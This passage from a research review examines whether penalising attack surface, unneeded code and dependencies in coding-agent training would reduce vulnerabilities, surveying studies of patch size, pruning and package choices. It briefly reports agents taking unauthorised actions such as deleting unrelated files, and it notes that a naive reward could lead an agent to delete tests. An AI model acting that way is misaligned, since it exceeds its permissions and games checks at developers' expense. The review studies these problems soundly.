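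Zimmermann and colleagues also tried to predict vulnerabilities from the particular components each binary depended on. These predictions had lower precision than those from conventional metrics but substantially higher recall. The researchers reasoned that dependencies indicate what a program does, since programs that use the internet tend to share dependencies and may have similar weaknesses. If this is right, which components a patch connects to could matter more than how many connections it adds.

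Measures of distance from the attack surface have been less successful predictors. Munaiah and Meneely, who developed one such measure, accept in *Data-driven Insights from Vulnerability Discovery Metrics* that it may not improve precision and recall much. They value it because programmers can use it to see that a change is close to an entry point.

Munaiah and Meneely also tested whether several projects could share the same thresholds. They calculated thresholds for eight metrics of size, complexity and history from six large projects, then applied them to Chromium. On average, the files above a threshold included 23.85% of the files with a past vulnerability. The figure was 17.22% for cyclomatic complexity and 11.37% for lines of code. The best metric, at 69.85%, measured how widely a file's contributors spread their work across other files, which an agent can't control. This suggests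 that a single complexity limit may work poorly for training tasks from many projects.

None of this refutes Manadhata and Wing, whose metric was never meant to count flaws. Researchers have accordingly used entry points and reachability to rate how exploitable known vulnerabilities are, which is sensible but starts from flaws already found. To test whether a larger surface makes attacks easier and more damaging, researchers would need to measure successful attacks and their consequences as well as count vulnerabilities.

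### Patches written by AI

The studies so far cover code that people wrote, and AI systems may make different mistakes. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025, since updated) looked for new vulnerabilities in patches for SWE-bench issues. They used Llama 3.3 to generate patches for over 20,000 issues and GPT-5.4 nano for the 2,294 issues in the test set. They also analysed published patches for the test set from four coding agents.

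The researchers ran three static analysers on the files before and after each patch and inspected a file only if at least two tools reported new flaws in it. The first author then judged whether each finding was a plausible threat. Llama introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 12 in the developers' own patches for the same issues. Among the agents, OpenHands introduced 44, SWE-agent 4, AutoCodeRover 3 and HoneyComb 2.

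In the table, each pair of figures gives the average for vulnerable patches followed by the average for all of that system's patches.

| System | Issues with a vulnerable patch | Files changed | Lines of Python | Cyclomatic complexity per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 131 | 1.72 / 1.25 | 1,740 / 2,218 | 2.88 / 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 | 2.00 / 0.98 | 320 / 524 | 4.21 / 3.65 |
| OpenHands | 11 | 344.27 / 11.38 | 1,219 / 1,591 | 4.02 / 4.51 |
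| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 1.33 / 1.07 | 387 / 1,295 | 7.35 / 4.30 |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 1.50 / 1.46 | 1,591 / 1,764 | 6.47 / 4.36 |
| SWE-agent | 4 | 5.75 / 3.02 | 2,104 / 1,616 | 3.80 / 4.41 |

Vulnerable patches changed more files than other patches in all six systems. Only Llama and OpenHands had enough cases for statistical conclusions, and the OpenHands average depends heavily on a few extreme patches. Three issues account for 35 of the 44 OpenHands vulnerabilities, and the patch for one of them was more than 500,000 lines long. The Llama difference is more reliable but smaller, at about half a file.

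By contrast, vulnerable patches had fewer lines of code in five of the six systems. This is weak evidence about edit size. The researchers asked Llama to output complete files, so its line count partly reflects how long the files already were. Several of the agents' averages also look more like file lengths than edit lengths. Vulnerable patches were more complex in three systems and less complex in the other three.

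Sajadi and colleagues point out a possible flaw even in the result for files. Larger or more heavily modified files give the analysers more opportunities to agree on a warning, and a patch that touches more files has more chances to contain a warning that passes the filter. Issues that require changes in many places may also be harder. The researchers describe the number of files as an indicator of risk and don't claim that it is a cause.

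Two of their cases show how size might matter in one patch and not in another. In the first, Django, a web framework, produced invalid database queries because a sorting instruction ended up in the wrong place. Its developers removed the instruction before building the query. OpenHands instead rewrote the validation code with handwritten database commands and inserted field names directly into them, which could let an attacker alter the query. A penalty for large changes might have discouraged that rewrite, since it bypassed protections the project already had.

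In the second case, the issue was a request for stronger password hashing, which turns passwords into codes that are hard to reverse. The project already had a hasher that used Argon2, an algorithm that resists guessing attacks, but Llama wrote a new one with SHA-256, which lacks that protection. Because the new hasher was simpler, it would have scored better on a complexity metric. Sajadi and colleagues describe this as one of several cases in which Llama replaced existing code with something simpler and less secure.

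In *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes*, Shimmi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) studied the image-processing program ImageMagick and collected 76 security fixes that introduced a new vulnerability. They examined four closely and found that these often coincided with a growing backlog of unresolved issues, but four cases from one project can't establish a general pattern.

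A 2018 fix made a block of memory one element larger to stop a program from writing past the end of the block. For some images the block was still too small. The new flaw lasted 313 days and six releases, until developers changed the same expression again to guarantee a minimum size. Counts of entry points, files and changed lines would be nearly the same for the flawed fix and the correct one.

### From prediction to reward

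A metric can predict vulnerabilities without affecting them. In the Vista study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that binaries in which tests had exercised more blocks of code also had more vulnerabilities, with a correlation of 0.157. This is probably because large binaries have more blocks to test. Removing tests would not make Windows safer, but a reward based on this correlation would encourage an agent to remove them.

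File length could similarly make complexity seem to cause vulnerabilities. In the Firefox data of Shin and Williams, the median vulnerable file had 363 lines and the median neutral file had 33. Suppose every line has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a vulnerability. A 363-line file then has about a 3.6% chance of being vulnerable, and a 33-line file about 0.33%. Long files also contain more branches, so complexity would predict vulnerabilities well even though it had no effect on them.

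In this imaginary program, an agent would not reduce the risk by rewriting the long file with fewer branches but the same number of lines. Splitting it into 11 files of 33 lines would not reduce the risk either, although each new file would look safer. Deleting 330 unnecessary lines would reduce the risk by more than 90%. Someone who looked only at the correlation would expect all three changes to help.

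The amount of scrutiny could have a similar effect. Studies that rely on reported vulnerabilities miss those nobody has found. If security researchers spend more time on old, complex or popular code, they will find more flaws there, and the metrics associated with such code will appear to predict risk. Du and colleagues note another source of labeling error. When a fix changes how other code must call a function, developers have to edit the callers too, and the procedure then labels those callers vulnerable even if they were sound.

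Some security fixes make the metrics worse. Suppose a function copies data without checking its length, and an agent adds an "if" statement that rejects anything too long. This raises the function's cyclomatic complexity by 1. It also raises its LEOPARD score, because LEOPARD treats an "if" without an "else" as a possible sign of a missing check. Functions with many conditions may well be riskier than others in the same program, but this function is safer with the extra condition than without it.

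The studies compare different files, which vary in purpose, age, popularity and the number of people who have worked on them. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, where most of those things are the same. A relationship that holds between files could therefore disappear or even reverse between attempts. The study by Sajadi and colleagues is more relevant to a reward because it compares patches, but those patches address different issues.

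The case for an attack surface reward rests on causal reasoning as well as correlations. Removing an endpoint that nobody needs also removes every attack that is possible only through that endpoint. Deleting unused code likewise removes any flaws inside it. The causal argument is therefore strongest for rewards that discourage functionality the task doesn't require, and much weaker for rewards that encourage an agent to restructure necessary code until it looks simpler.

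### Testing for an effect

Researchers could start with a test that requires no training. They would have an existing agent attempt each task many times, keep the programs that pass the functional tests, and calculate each one's attack surface score. They would then attack each program. For tasks with both secure and insecure solutions, they could pair one of each and calculate how often the secure one had the lower score, counting ties as half. A result near 50% would mean that the metric was not useful for choosing between solutions to the same task, even if it predicted vulnerabilities well across files.

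A good result would justify a training experiment, but would not replace one, because training changes what the agent produces. The experiment would start several copies of the same model on the same tasks with the same amount of training:

- One copy would receive a reward for passing tests.
- Another would receive the same reward with a penalty for attack surface.
- A third would have a penalty for the length of the patch instead, adjusted so that its patches ended up about as short as those of the copy with the surface penalty.

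The third copy is there because an agent that avoids new entry points will probably also write less code. If both penalties made attacks equally rare, there would be little reason to prefer the more complicated penalty.

Researchers should measure the outcome by attacking running programs from tasks the models had not seen, and should report the share of tasks each model solved. The results would support using the metric as a reward if successful attacks fell by more than they did under the length penalty, with little or no loss of functionality. If the surface score fell but attacks succeeded as often as before, the metric would have failed as a reward, though it might still help in deciding what to review. Researchers should also record what each successful attack gave access to, since a smaller surface might limit the damage without reducing the number of flaws.

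The choice of tasks would largely determine whether such an experiment could detect anything. Sajadi and colleagues confirmed vulnerabilities in SWE-agent's patches for only 4 of 2,294 issues. Their method misses some flaws, but at that rate a penalty that halved the number would only reduce it from 4 to 2, a difference that could easily be chance. Tasks with a known security risk need far fewer attempts. If about half of the solutions were insecure, 450 independent tasks for each model would be enough to distinguish a difference of roughly 7 percentage points from chance. But these tasks mostly test whether an agent handles a necessary input safely. The experiment would also need ordinary tasks where the agent could add an endpoint or permission nobody requested, because a penalty for attack surface is most likely to help there.

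## How much unneeded code do coding agents write?

A penalty for attack surface can only help if agents add things that a task doesn't need. Patch size is the easiest evidence to collect, and by that measure agents add a lot. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 repair systems with the developers' own fixes for the same SWE-bench Verified tasks. All 28 changed more lines than the developers, and the median system changed 121.78% more. The median increase was 13.06% for files edited and 43.99% for added cyclomatic complexity.

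Patch size is hard to interpret, though. The four systems with the largest patches, each averaging more than eleven times the size of the developers' patches, were also the four that most often left in test edits or scripts for reproducing the bug. The comparison also depends on the benchmark. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) studied 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved. Claude's patches were larger than the reference patches on one benchmark, smaller on another and about the same size on the other three, including SWE-bench Verified. On the benchmark where Claude's patches were smaller, comments and documentation made up a third of the reference patches.

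In everyday development, agents and people submit changes of about the same size. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared about 31,000 pull requests (proposals to merge a change) from agents with about 6,100 from people. The median pull request changed 90 lines for agents and 88 for people. However, developers later removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had introduced, compared with 4.10% of those introduced by people. They typically removed the agents' code after 3 days and the people's after 34. Agents did more documentation and testing work, so the two groups weren't doing quite the same tasks.

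### Reverting a patch block by block

Goel and colleagues tested directly whether each part of a patch was needed. They took 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, all working through GitHub's Copilot CLI agent. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. Their method has four steps:

1. Replay the agent's run by repeating its edits in order on the original files, recording which step last wrote each line. On SWE-bench Verified, 96.7% of the replays reproduced the submitted patch exactly, and the researchers dropped the rest.
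2. Split the final patch into blocks. A block is a continuous stretch of changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as one block.
3. Revert one block to the original code and leave the rest of the patch in place.
4. Rerun the task's tests. If they fail, the block is needed. If they still pass, it is unneeded. Then restore the block and move on to the next.

The result for a patch is its necessity precision:

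necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks

Goel and colleagues mainly report this for code blocks. SWE-bench resets the test files before grading, so reverting a test the agent wrote can't affect the outcome.

They illustrate the method with a function that reads dates and crashes on empty text when it should return nothing. An agent's patch has four blocks: a check on the input's type, the fix itself, a renamed variable and a debug logging line. The test fails only when the fix is reverted, so necessity precision is 1/4.

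If a patch contains two checks that do the same job, the score counts both as unneeded because either can be removed while the other remains, even though one has to stay. A patch with a single code block always scores 1, however much unneeded code the block contains, because reverting the block brings the bug back.

### What the extra code consists of

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to the figure from Luo and colleagues. The ratio was 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code blocks alone. Agents therefore wrote slightly less code than the developers but many more tests.

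Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code, and the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them. The projects' existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%. A reward that penalised every added line would discourage agents from writing these useful tests.

On average, about 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded (a necessity precision of 0.887). This average includes the many patches with only one code block. Across all patches, 3,987 of roughly 15,200 code blocks were unneeded, or 26%.

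*What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) tracked 12,343 Python functions in agents' pull requests and found that 2.6% were removed before merging. Three quarters of the pull requests were merged without any revision, and in the rest, 9.9% of the functions were removed. These rates can only roughly be compared with the 11%, because developers may delete a function when their plans change and may keep one that nobody needs.

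On DeepSWE, where the tasks are to add new features, code made up 58% of the agents' extra edits, compared with 21% on SWE-bench Verified. The agents' patches had an average necessity precision of 0.797, which means that about a fifth of the code blocks in an average patch were unneeded. The developers' patches scored 0.785.

Most of the unneeded code changes the program's behavior. For 3,559 of the unneeded blocks on SWE-bench Verified, a language model wrote short scripts that called the changed code, and the researchers ran the scripts with and without each block. The output differed for 89% of the blocks. Some of these raised or suppressed an error on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The other 11%, such as duplicate checks, were inert.

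### Why the comparison with developers changes sign

On SWE-bench Verified, agents at first appear to leave slightly less unneeded code than developers, with a necessity precision of 0.887 compared with 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more.

But a benchmark's tests don't cover everything a developer meant to fix, so some of the code classified as unneeded is deliberate. To allow for this, Goel and colleagues also ran the scripts on the developers' version of the program.

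| Behaviour of the developers' version | Share of agents' unneeded blocks |
|---|---|
| Matches the agent's patch with the block | 35.5% |
| Matches the agent's patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Mixed, or matches neither | 8.5% |
| No difference with or without the block | 11.5% |

The stricter check reclassifies the blocks in the first row as needed, because the developers had chosen the same behaviour. This raises the agents' score from 0.887 to 0.925 and the developers' score from 0.864 to 0.970, so the agents go from leading by 2.3 percentage points to trailing by 4.5. Under this check, 12 models do worse than the developers and none does better.

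Part of the reversal follows from how the check works. A developer's patch always matches itself, so any block in it that changes behaviour counts as needed, but an agent's block must match a solution the agent never saw. As a result, the check reclassified 84% of the developers' unneeded blocks but only 35% of the agents'. When Goel and colleagues counted every change in behaviour as needed, the agents were slightly ahead again, at 0.978 against 0.970.

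The comparison therefore depends on how one treats behaviour that the developers didn't include, which may be unwanted or may handle a case they overlooked. For attack surface, the 44.6% matters more than the result of the comparison. That is 1,586 blocks, about a tenth of all the code blocks that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, and each made the program do something that the developers' fix did not.

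Goel and colleagues have not yet had people judge whether the flagged blocks should be removed. As a partial check, they looked at whether each block lay outside every function the developers had changed, and 43% of the flagged blocks did. Necessity was a much better predictor of this than block size, which did no better than chance.

### Differences between models

The amount of unneeded code varies a lot between models of similar ability. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4%, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between resolve rate and necessity precision was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Running a model in a different agent program, such as Claude Code, changed its score by at most 0.016.

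On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. It was still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model had solved. One possible reason is that longer tasks leave more room for additions. In the tasks that *SWE-Touch* (2026) sampled, the reference patches averaged 730.2 changed lines on DeepSWE and 13.3 on SWE-bench Verified.

The correlation across 17 models is weak evidence that a reward for leaner code would make agents worse at long tasks. Kimi K3 solved 66.4% of the DeepSWE tasks with a necessity precision of 0.822, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 68.1% with a precision of 0.730. A model can evidently solve about as many tasks while writing less unneeded code.

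Luo and colleagues did find a link between success and patch *size* on SWE-bench Verified. The 12 systems with the highest resolve rates changed 223% more lines than the developers, and the 12 with the lowest changed 118% more. Systems that revised their patches repeatedly also produced much larger ones. Patch size includes tests and scripts, so success can be linked to size even if it isn't linked to unneeded code.

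### Removing unneeded code after the fact

If a tool could reliably delete unneeded code from a finished patch, there would be less reason to change how agents are trained. Goel and colleagues tried three ways to do this on SWE-bench Verified, without using the benchmark's hidden tests to decide what to remove.

The simplest approach was to stop the agent the first time all of its own tests passed. This raised necessity precision only from 0.700 to 0.710 on the affected patches, because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

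In a self-audit, a model reviewed its finished patch and had to justify or remove each block of code. When the original model was unavailable, a closely related one did the audit.

The third approach, pruning, reverts each code block in turn and leaves it out if the agent's own tests still pass. A more careful version also requires the project's existing tests to pass.

In the table, precision is the share of removed code blocks that were unneeded under the stricter check, and recall is the share of all unneeded code blocks that the method removed.

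| Method | Patches | Precision | Recall | Patches that still resolve the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at first passing run | 3,031 | – | – | 97.3% |
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 2,495 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

The self-audit did little damage but missed almost two thirds of the unneeded code. The models were somewhat selective in what they dropped. Among blocks that the benchmark's tests didn't require, they dropped 40.5% of those that added behaviour absent from the developers' version, but only 14.7% of those that matched that version.

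Pruning found about twice as much, but more than half of what it removed was needed. The 89.1% figure also overstates pruning's safety, because pruning never removes a patch's last code block and so could not alter the 1,468 patches that had only one. All the failures must have come from the other 1,027 patches, which implies that pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could have changed. Most of the mistaken removals were of code whose behaviour neither set of tests exercised. Pruning could remove a security check that no test covers for the same reason.

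Luo and colleagues trained a separate model, RECAP, on pairs of long and short patches to rewrite finished patches more concisely. They applied it to the output of four repair systems, and the average patch went from 242.14% larger than the developers' to 4.24% larger. Without any tests to check its work, RECAP raised the number of solved tasks by 4 to 24 out of 500 for three of the systems and lowered it by 4 for the other. For the system that gained 24, RECAP fixed 43 failing patches and broke 19 working ones.

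These results are much better than those from prompting. When Luo and colleagues gave the same rewriting job to Claude 4.5 Sonnet without special training, each system lost between 29 and 44 solved tasks. Repair systems explicitly told to keep changes small from the start produced patches about as large as those from systems without that instruction. However, RECAP's results concern size, and Luo and colleagues did not test whether the remaining code was needed.

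### Leftovers from the search for a fix

Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for unneeded code in *TRIM*. They think an agent tries one idea after another until the tests pass, and leaves the remains of failed ideas in the patch because it has no reason to remove them. In one of their examples, an agent fixed a memory leak in the Linux kernel by changing 21 lines over three rounds of editing and testing. Only three of those lines were necessary, and they were identical to the developers' fix.

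Mathai and colleagues define "slop" as the difference in length between an agent's patch and the shortest working patch that can be made by deleting code from it. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) instead measures how much of the code is redundant and how concentrated its complexity is in a few places. Its measures don't count a tidy function that nobody needs, but they do count a convoluted function that the program depends on, which isn't slop under Mathai and colleagues' definition.

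Finding the shortest patch would mean trying every combination of deletions, so the TRIM algorithm uses the history of the agent's run as a shortcut. It first tries deleting everything the agent wrote between one test run and the next, then all the remaining changes to a file, and finally individual edits. It accepts a deletion only if the tests still pass, and it can repeat each stage until it finds nothing more to delete.

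TRIM shortened patches for Linux kernel vulnerabilities by 17.9% to 32.9%, depending on which of four agent programs wrote them. This reduced by at most 1.1 percentage points the share of patches that stopped the crash and that a language model judged equivalent to the developers' fix. Agents that tried to shorten the patches themselves removed much less, and 3.8% to 44.9% of their attempts were invalid, for instance because the bug came back or the patch grew.

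These amounts conflict less with those of Goel and colleagues than they seem to. Mathai and colleagues left out the 140 kernel bugs whose fixes were a single edit, while Goel and colleagues' average includes single-block patches, which always score 1. In SWE-bench Verified patches with at least two code blocks, about a quarter of the blocks were unneeded. The kernel experiments also used a weaker test, a script that reproduces the crash, so more code could be removed without causing a failure.

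The main disagreement is over why agents write unneeded code. Goel and colleagues classified each step of a run by its purpose and found that 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks came from steps in which the agent was writing its fix, and another 11% from later revisions of the fix. Debugging steps, in which the agent explores the code, reproduces the bug or tests a hypothesis, produced only 154 blocks, or 3.9%.

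Some of this depends on how each study labels code. Suppose an agent guesses that a missing lock is causing a crash and adds one. The test still fails, and the agent leaves the lock in place while it fixes the true cause. Mathai and colleagues count the lock as a leftover from the search. Goel and colleagues would probably attribute it to the fix, as they do with any change the agent treats as part of its intended solution. They also assign each block of code to the last step that touched it, so code that began as an experiment counts as part of the fix if the agent later revised it.

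The studies also tested different agents. For SWE-bench Verified, Mathai and colleagues used SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Luo and colleagues found that this combination changed nearly eight times as many lines as the developers did, and *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that SWE-agent added 1.6 to 2.0 new files per patch. About half of the lines that TRIM removed from Mathai and colleagues' patches were scratch scripts, more than a third were build and configuration files, and only 11.5% were source code. TRIM didn't shrink 237 of the 327 patches. Goel and colleagues, who mostly tested newer models, found that scratch scripts and debugging output almost never remained in the final patch. The most likely explanation for the difference on this benchmark is that newer agents are better at removing their temporary code.

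The kernel results are harder to dismiss because they include runs by more recent models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. TRIM's first stage deletes whole rounds of editing, so its share of the total reduction roughly indicates how much of the unneeded code came from abandoned attempts. That share was between about a third and two thirds, depending on the agent program. The rest came from rounds that also contained code the fix needed, which fits Goel and colleagues' account better.

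TRIM's success doesn't show that the search caused the excess, either. A method that used only the finished patch, without the history of the run, removed almost as much (31.5% against 32.9%) for the one agent program where the researchers compared them. Using the history mainly halved the number of test runs, which saves considerable time when each kernel test takes about 30 minutes. To establish the cause, someone would need to apply both methods to the same runs.

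The cause of unneeded code matters most for cleanup tools. A tool that deletes failed experiments as the agent works would help if Mathai and colleagues are right, but would have little to remove if Goel and colleagues are. A reward based on the final patch would apply in both cases, because it would penalize unneeded code regardless of when the agent wrote it.

### Unneeded code and attack surface

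Neither study measured whether the unneeded code enlarges the attack surface. Mathai and colleagues give a smaller attack surface as one reason for wanting compact security fixes, but they counted lines and edits, not entry points or permissions. Goel and colleagues showed that most unneeded blocks change what a program does, which could improve or weaken security. For example, a block that suppresses an error may let malformed input get further into the program, while one that rejects malformed input leaves an attacker fewer inputs to exploit. Both would count as unneeded if the tests never supplied such input.

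To find out whether unneeded code enlarges a program's attack surface, researchers could revert each block that Goel and colleagues flagged and compare the program's entry points, permissions and reachable functions before and after. This would not require training a model. DeepSWE would probably be the more informative benchmark, since a 730-line feature is more likely to add a new endpoint than a 13-line bug fix. If reverting most of the blocks left those measures unchanged, a reward for removing unneeded code might make patches easier to review without making the programs much harder to attack.

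## Do coding agents add dependencies and features that nobody asked for?

Agents add outside packages that a task doesn't need, at least when they build a program from scratch. They seem to do this less in existing projects, although the two main studies disagree about how often. There is less research on whole features that nobody requested.

A program's dependency surface consists of the outside packages it declares and the packages they pull in. These packages affect security even though they are not entry points in Manadhata and Wing's sense. A flaw in a package becomes a flaw in the program if an attacker can reach it, and anyone who takes over the package can put code into every program that installs it. Developers choose only a small part of this surface directly. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) cites research in which one declared dependency brought in a median of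 8 to 10 more.

### A security prompt and 400 applications

For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote specifications for 100 small and medium-sized web applications. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, built each application twice, with two different prompts. One prompt contained the specification and asked for a runnable application with a list of its dependencies. The other added a paragraph of mandatory security requirements, such as hashing passwords, validating input, setting secure session cookies and preventing cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend. The paragraph was the same for every application, including those without users or passwords.

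Andročec ran a fixed set of scanners on the 400 applications. Some scanners analyzed the code, some checked the declared packages against databases of known vulnerabilities, and some probed the running application. Removing likely false positives left 6,721 findings.

| Measure | Without security paragraph | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.15 | 13.18 |
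| Findings per application, Codex | 20.04 | 13.84 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity advisories for dependencies | 198 | 344 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

Andročec estimates that the paragraph reduced findings by 35% (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%), after adjusting for the agent, programming language and application complexity. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell by almost half. But the number of direct dependencies roughly doubled, and an increase in applicable advisories (published notices of a known vulnerability in a package) raised total high-severity findings from 301 to 398.

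Most of the improvement came from adding missing security headers, tightening cookie settings and changing defaults that revealed too much. An agent has to choose all of these when it creates a new application, but in an existing project the developers have usually chosen them already. The same paragraph would therefore probably help less with the repository tasks that coding agents often train on.

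The findings are scanner reports, and Andročec did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of them. The high-severity dependency advisories come only from the Node.js applications, because the Python scanner didn't report severity and no scanner checked the PHP packages.

### Adjusting for the number of packages

The more packages a program declares, the more advisories a scanner is likely to report. To adjust for this, Andročec compared 86 pairs of Node.js applications. The same agent had built both applications in a pair from the same specification, one with the security paragraph and one without. High-severity advisories rose from 2.19 to 3.93 per application, but direct dependencies rose even more, from 4.49 to 9.87. The number of advisories per dependency was therefore

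without the paragraph: 2.19 / 4.49 ≈ 0.49

with the paragraph: 3.93 / 9.87 ≈ 0.40

This calculation gives more weight to applications with many dependencies. Andročec also averaged the rates for individual applications, which gave 0.366 without the paragraph and 0.371 with it. The rate per dependency didn't increase substantially by either method, so the agents were not choosing worse packages on average.

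But the adjustment doesn't remove the extra exposure. An application with four advisories has more known flaws to fix than one with two, however many packages it declares. The rate can also fall without any gain in security. Suppose a program has 4 packages and 2 advisories, and an agent adds 6 unnecessary packages that have none. The rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 advisories per package, although both known flaws remain and the program's security now also depends on the maintainers of six more packages.

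The advisories were also concentrated in a few packages. Of the 344 advisories in applications built with the security paragraph, 124 also appeared in the paired application built without it. The other 220 all came through three packages: the session store connect-sqlite3, the password hasher bcrypt, and the database driver sqlite3. Without those 220 advisories, the rate per dependency would have been roughly 0.15 instead of 0.40, so the rate barely changed partly by coincidence.

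The flaws were in the tools that the three packages use to compile parts of themselves, not in the packages' own code. Those tools run mainly during installation, so visitors to the finished website may be unable to reach many of the flaws. The flaws could still affect the machine that builds the application.

Other packages, such as bcryptjs and argon2, do the same jobs without these tools. Of the 79 Node.js applications that declared a package for one of these jobs, 12 used only such alternatives, and none of the 12 had a high-severity advisory. The other 67 all had at least one and averaged 5.1. The two groups averaged 9.1 and 10.6 direct dependencies, so counting packages would not have revealed most of the difference in advisories.

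This comparison is only suggestive. Andročec drew up the two lists of packages after seeing which ones had the advisories, and Claude Code built 11 of the 12 applications without any. The obvious next step is to repeat the experiment with a prompt that names the alternatives, which Andročec predicts would remove nearly all the high-severity dependency advisories.

### Login packages for applications without users

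Twenty of the Node.js specifications described applications with no users, accounts, roles or sessions. In the 38 comparable pairs built from them, 36 of the applications whose prompt included the security paragraph declared a login or session package, compared with 17 of those whose prompt didn't.

Some of the 36 may have had a use for the package. A common defence against CSRF stores a token in the visitor's session, which can be worthwhile even if nobody logs in. The paragraph also described its requirements as mandatory, so an agent could reasonably have read the requirement for secure session cookies as a request for sessions. The 17 are better evidence of unrequested additions, because neither the specification nor the rest of the prompt mentioned users or sessions. But Andročec counted declared packages, and it's unclear how many of the applications had a working login page.

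The experiment can't separate the effect of security wording from the effect of asking for more. The security paragraph made the prompt longer, named particular mechanisms and led the agents to build extra functionality, any of which could have changed the number of findings. Andročec suggests testing two more prompts: one with an unrelated paragraph of the same length, and one that requires the same protections but forbids new direct dependencies. The second prompt would come closest to showing what a dependency penalty might do.

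Other evidence on unrequested features is indirect. In a prompting guide for GPT-5.2, OpenAI (2025) warned that the model might write more code than the minimal specification required and advised developers to forbid extra features explicitly. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code took unauthorised actions, such as deleting unrelated files, in 17.1% of scenarios when the prompt did not state what it was allowed to do, and in none when it did. Both sources suggest that explicit limits help, but neither measured how often agents add unrequested features.

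### Packages in new projects

A more direct test is to give agents tasks that require no outside packages. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 programming tasks in each of four languages. They decided in advance which tasks an agent could solve with the standard library, the code that comes with the language. Claude Code still declared an outside package on 91.8% of those tasks, averaged across the languages, and on at least 84% in each language. Codex did so much less often in Python and JavaScript, but added packages in more than half of the eligible C++ tasks.

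The prompt may have inflated these rates, because its request for a file listing "all dependencies" could imply that there should be some. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gave agents 60 tasks that never mentioned dependencies, although each was written around a popular package. Claude Opus 5.5 declared no dependencies in 34 of 180 runs, including 21 of the 30 runs designed around packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry. So agents can do without packages on at least some tasks.

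Vangala and Malik also counted each program's packages at three stages:

- **Declared:** the packages the agent listed at the start.
- **Installed:** everything the package manager installed for the final, working version.
- **Loaded:** the packages whose files the program opened during a test run.

The numbers of packages declared, installed and loaded can differ widely. JavaScript projects installed an average of 11.4 times as many packages as the agent had declared, compared with 2.1 times for Python. About 49% of the declared JavaScript packages never loaded during the run. Some may serve functions that the run didn't use, so this figure may overstate the share that developers could safely remove. Because installing one JavaScript package often installs many others, the doubling of direct dependencies that Andročec reported probably understates how many packages the Node.js applications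 gained.

### How often agents add packages to existing projects

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) analysed 26,760 pull requests that coding agents made to popular GitHub repositories. The pull requests came from the *AIDev* collection and covered four language groups. Agents imported a library in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. Many of the most common additions were testing and development tools, which usually don't run in the finished product.

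The 1.3% figure is uncertain. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection and found 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 agent pull requests. About 24,000 of these changes (45%) were additions, whereas Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Singla and colleagues covered more languages and package systems, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

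The two groups may have parsed the files differently. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which seems low for an ecosystem known for its many small packages. Singla and colleagues don't report how many pull requests added dependencies, so a few very large pull requests could account for much of their total. Neither group could tell whether an added package was necessary.

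Singla and colleagues also checked whether each dependency version already had a published vulnerability when an agent or person chose it. How agents compare with people depends on the denominator used for the rates. The rates per pull request are calculated from the study's totals.

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Share with a known vulnerability | 2.46% | 1.64% |
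| Vulnerable choices per 100 pull requests | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

When adding or updating a dependency, agents were more likely than people to choose a vulnerable version, and in 86.58% of those cases a safe version was already available. But people introduced more vulnerable versions per pull request, because they changed dependencies far more often. They also fixed many more vulnerabilities. Singla and colleagues don't know whether agents and people were doing similar tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that agents manage dependencies worse than people would on the same work.

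### Unsafe versions and unneeded packages

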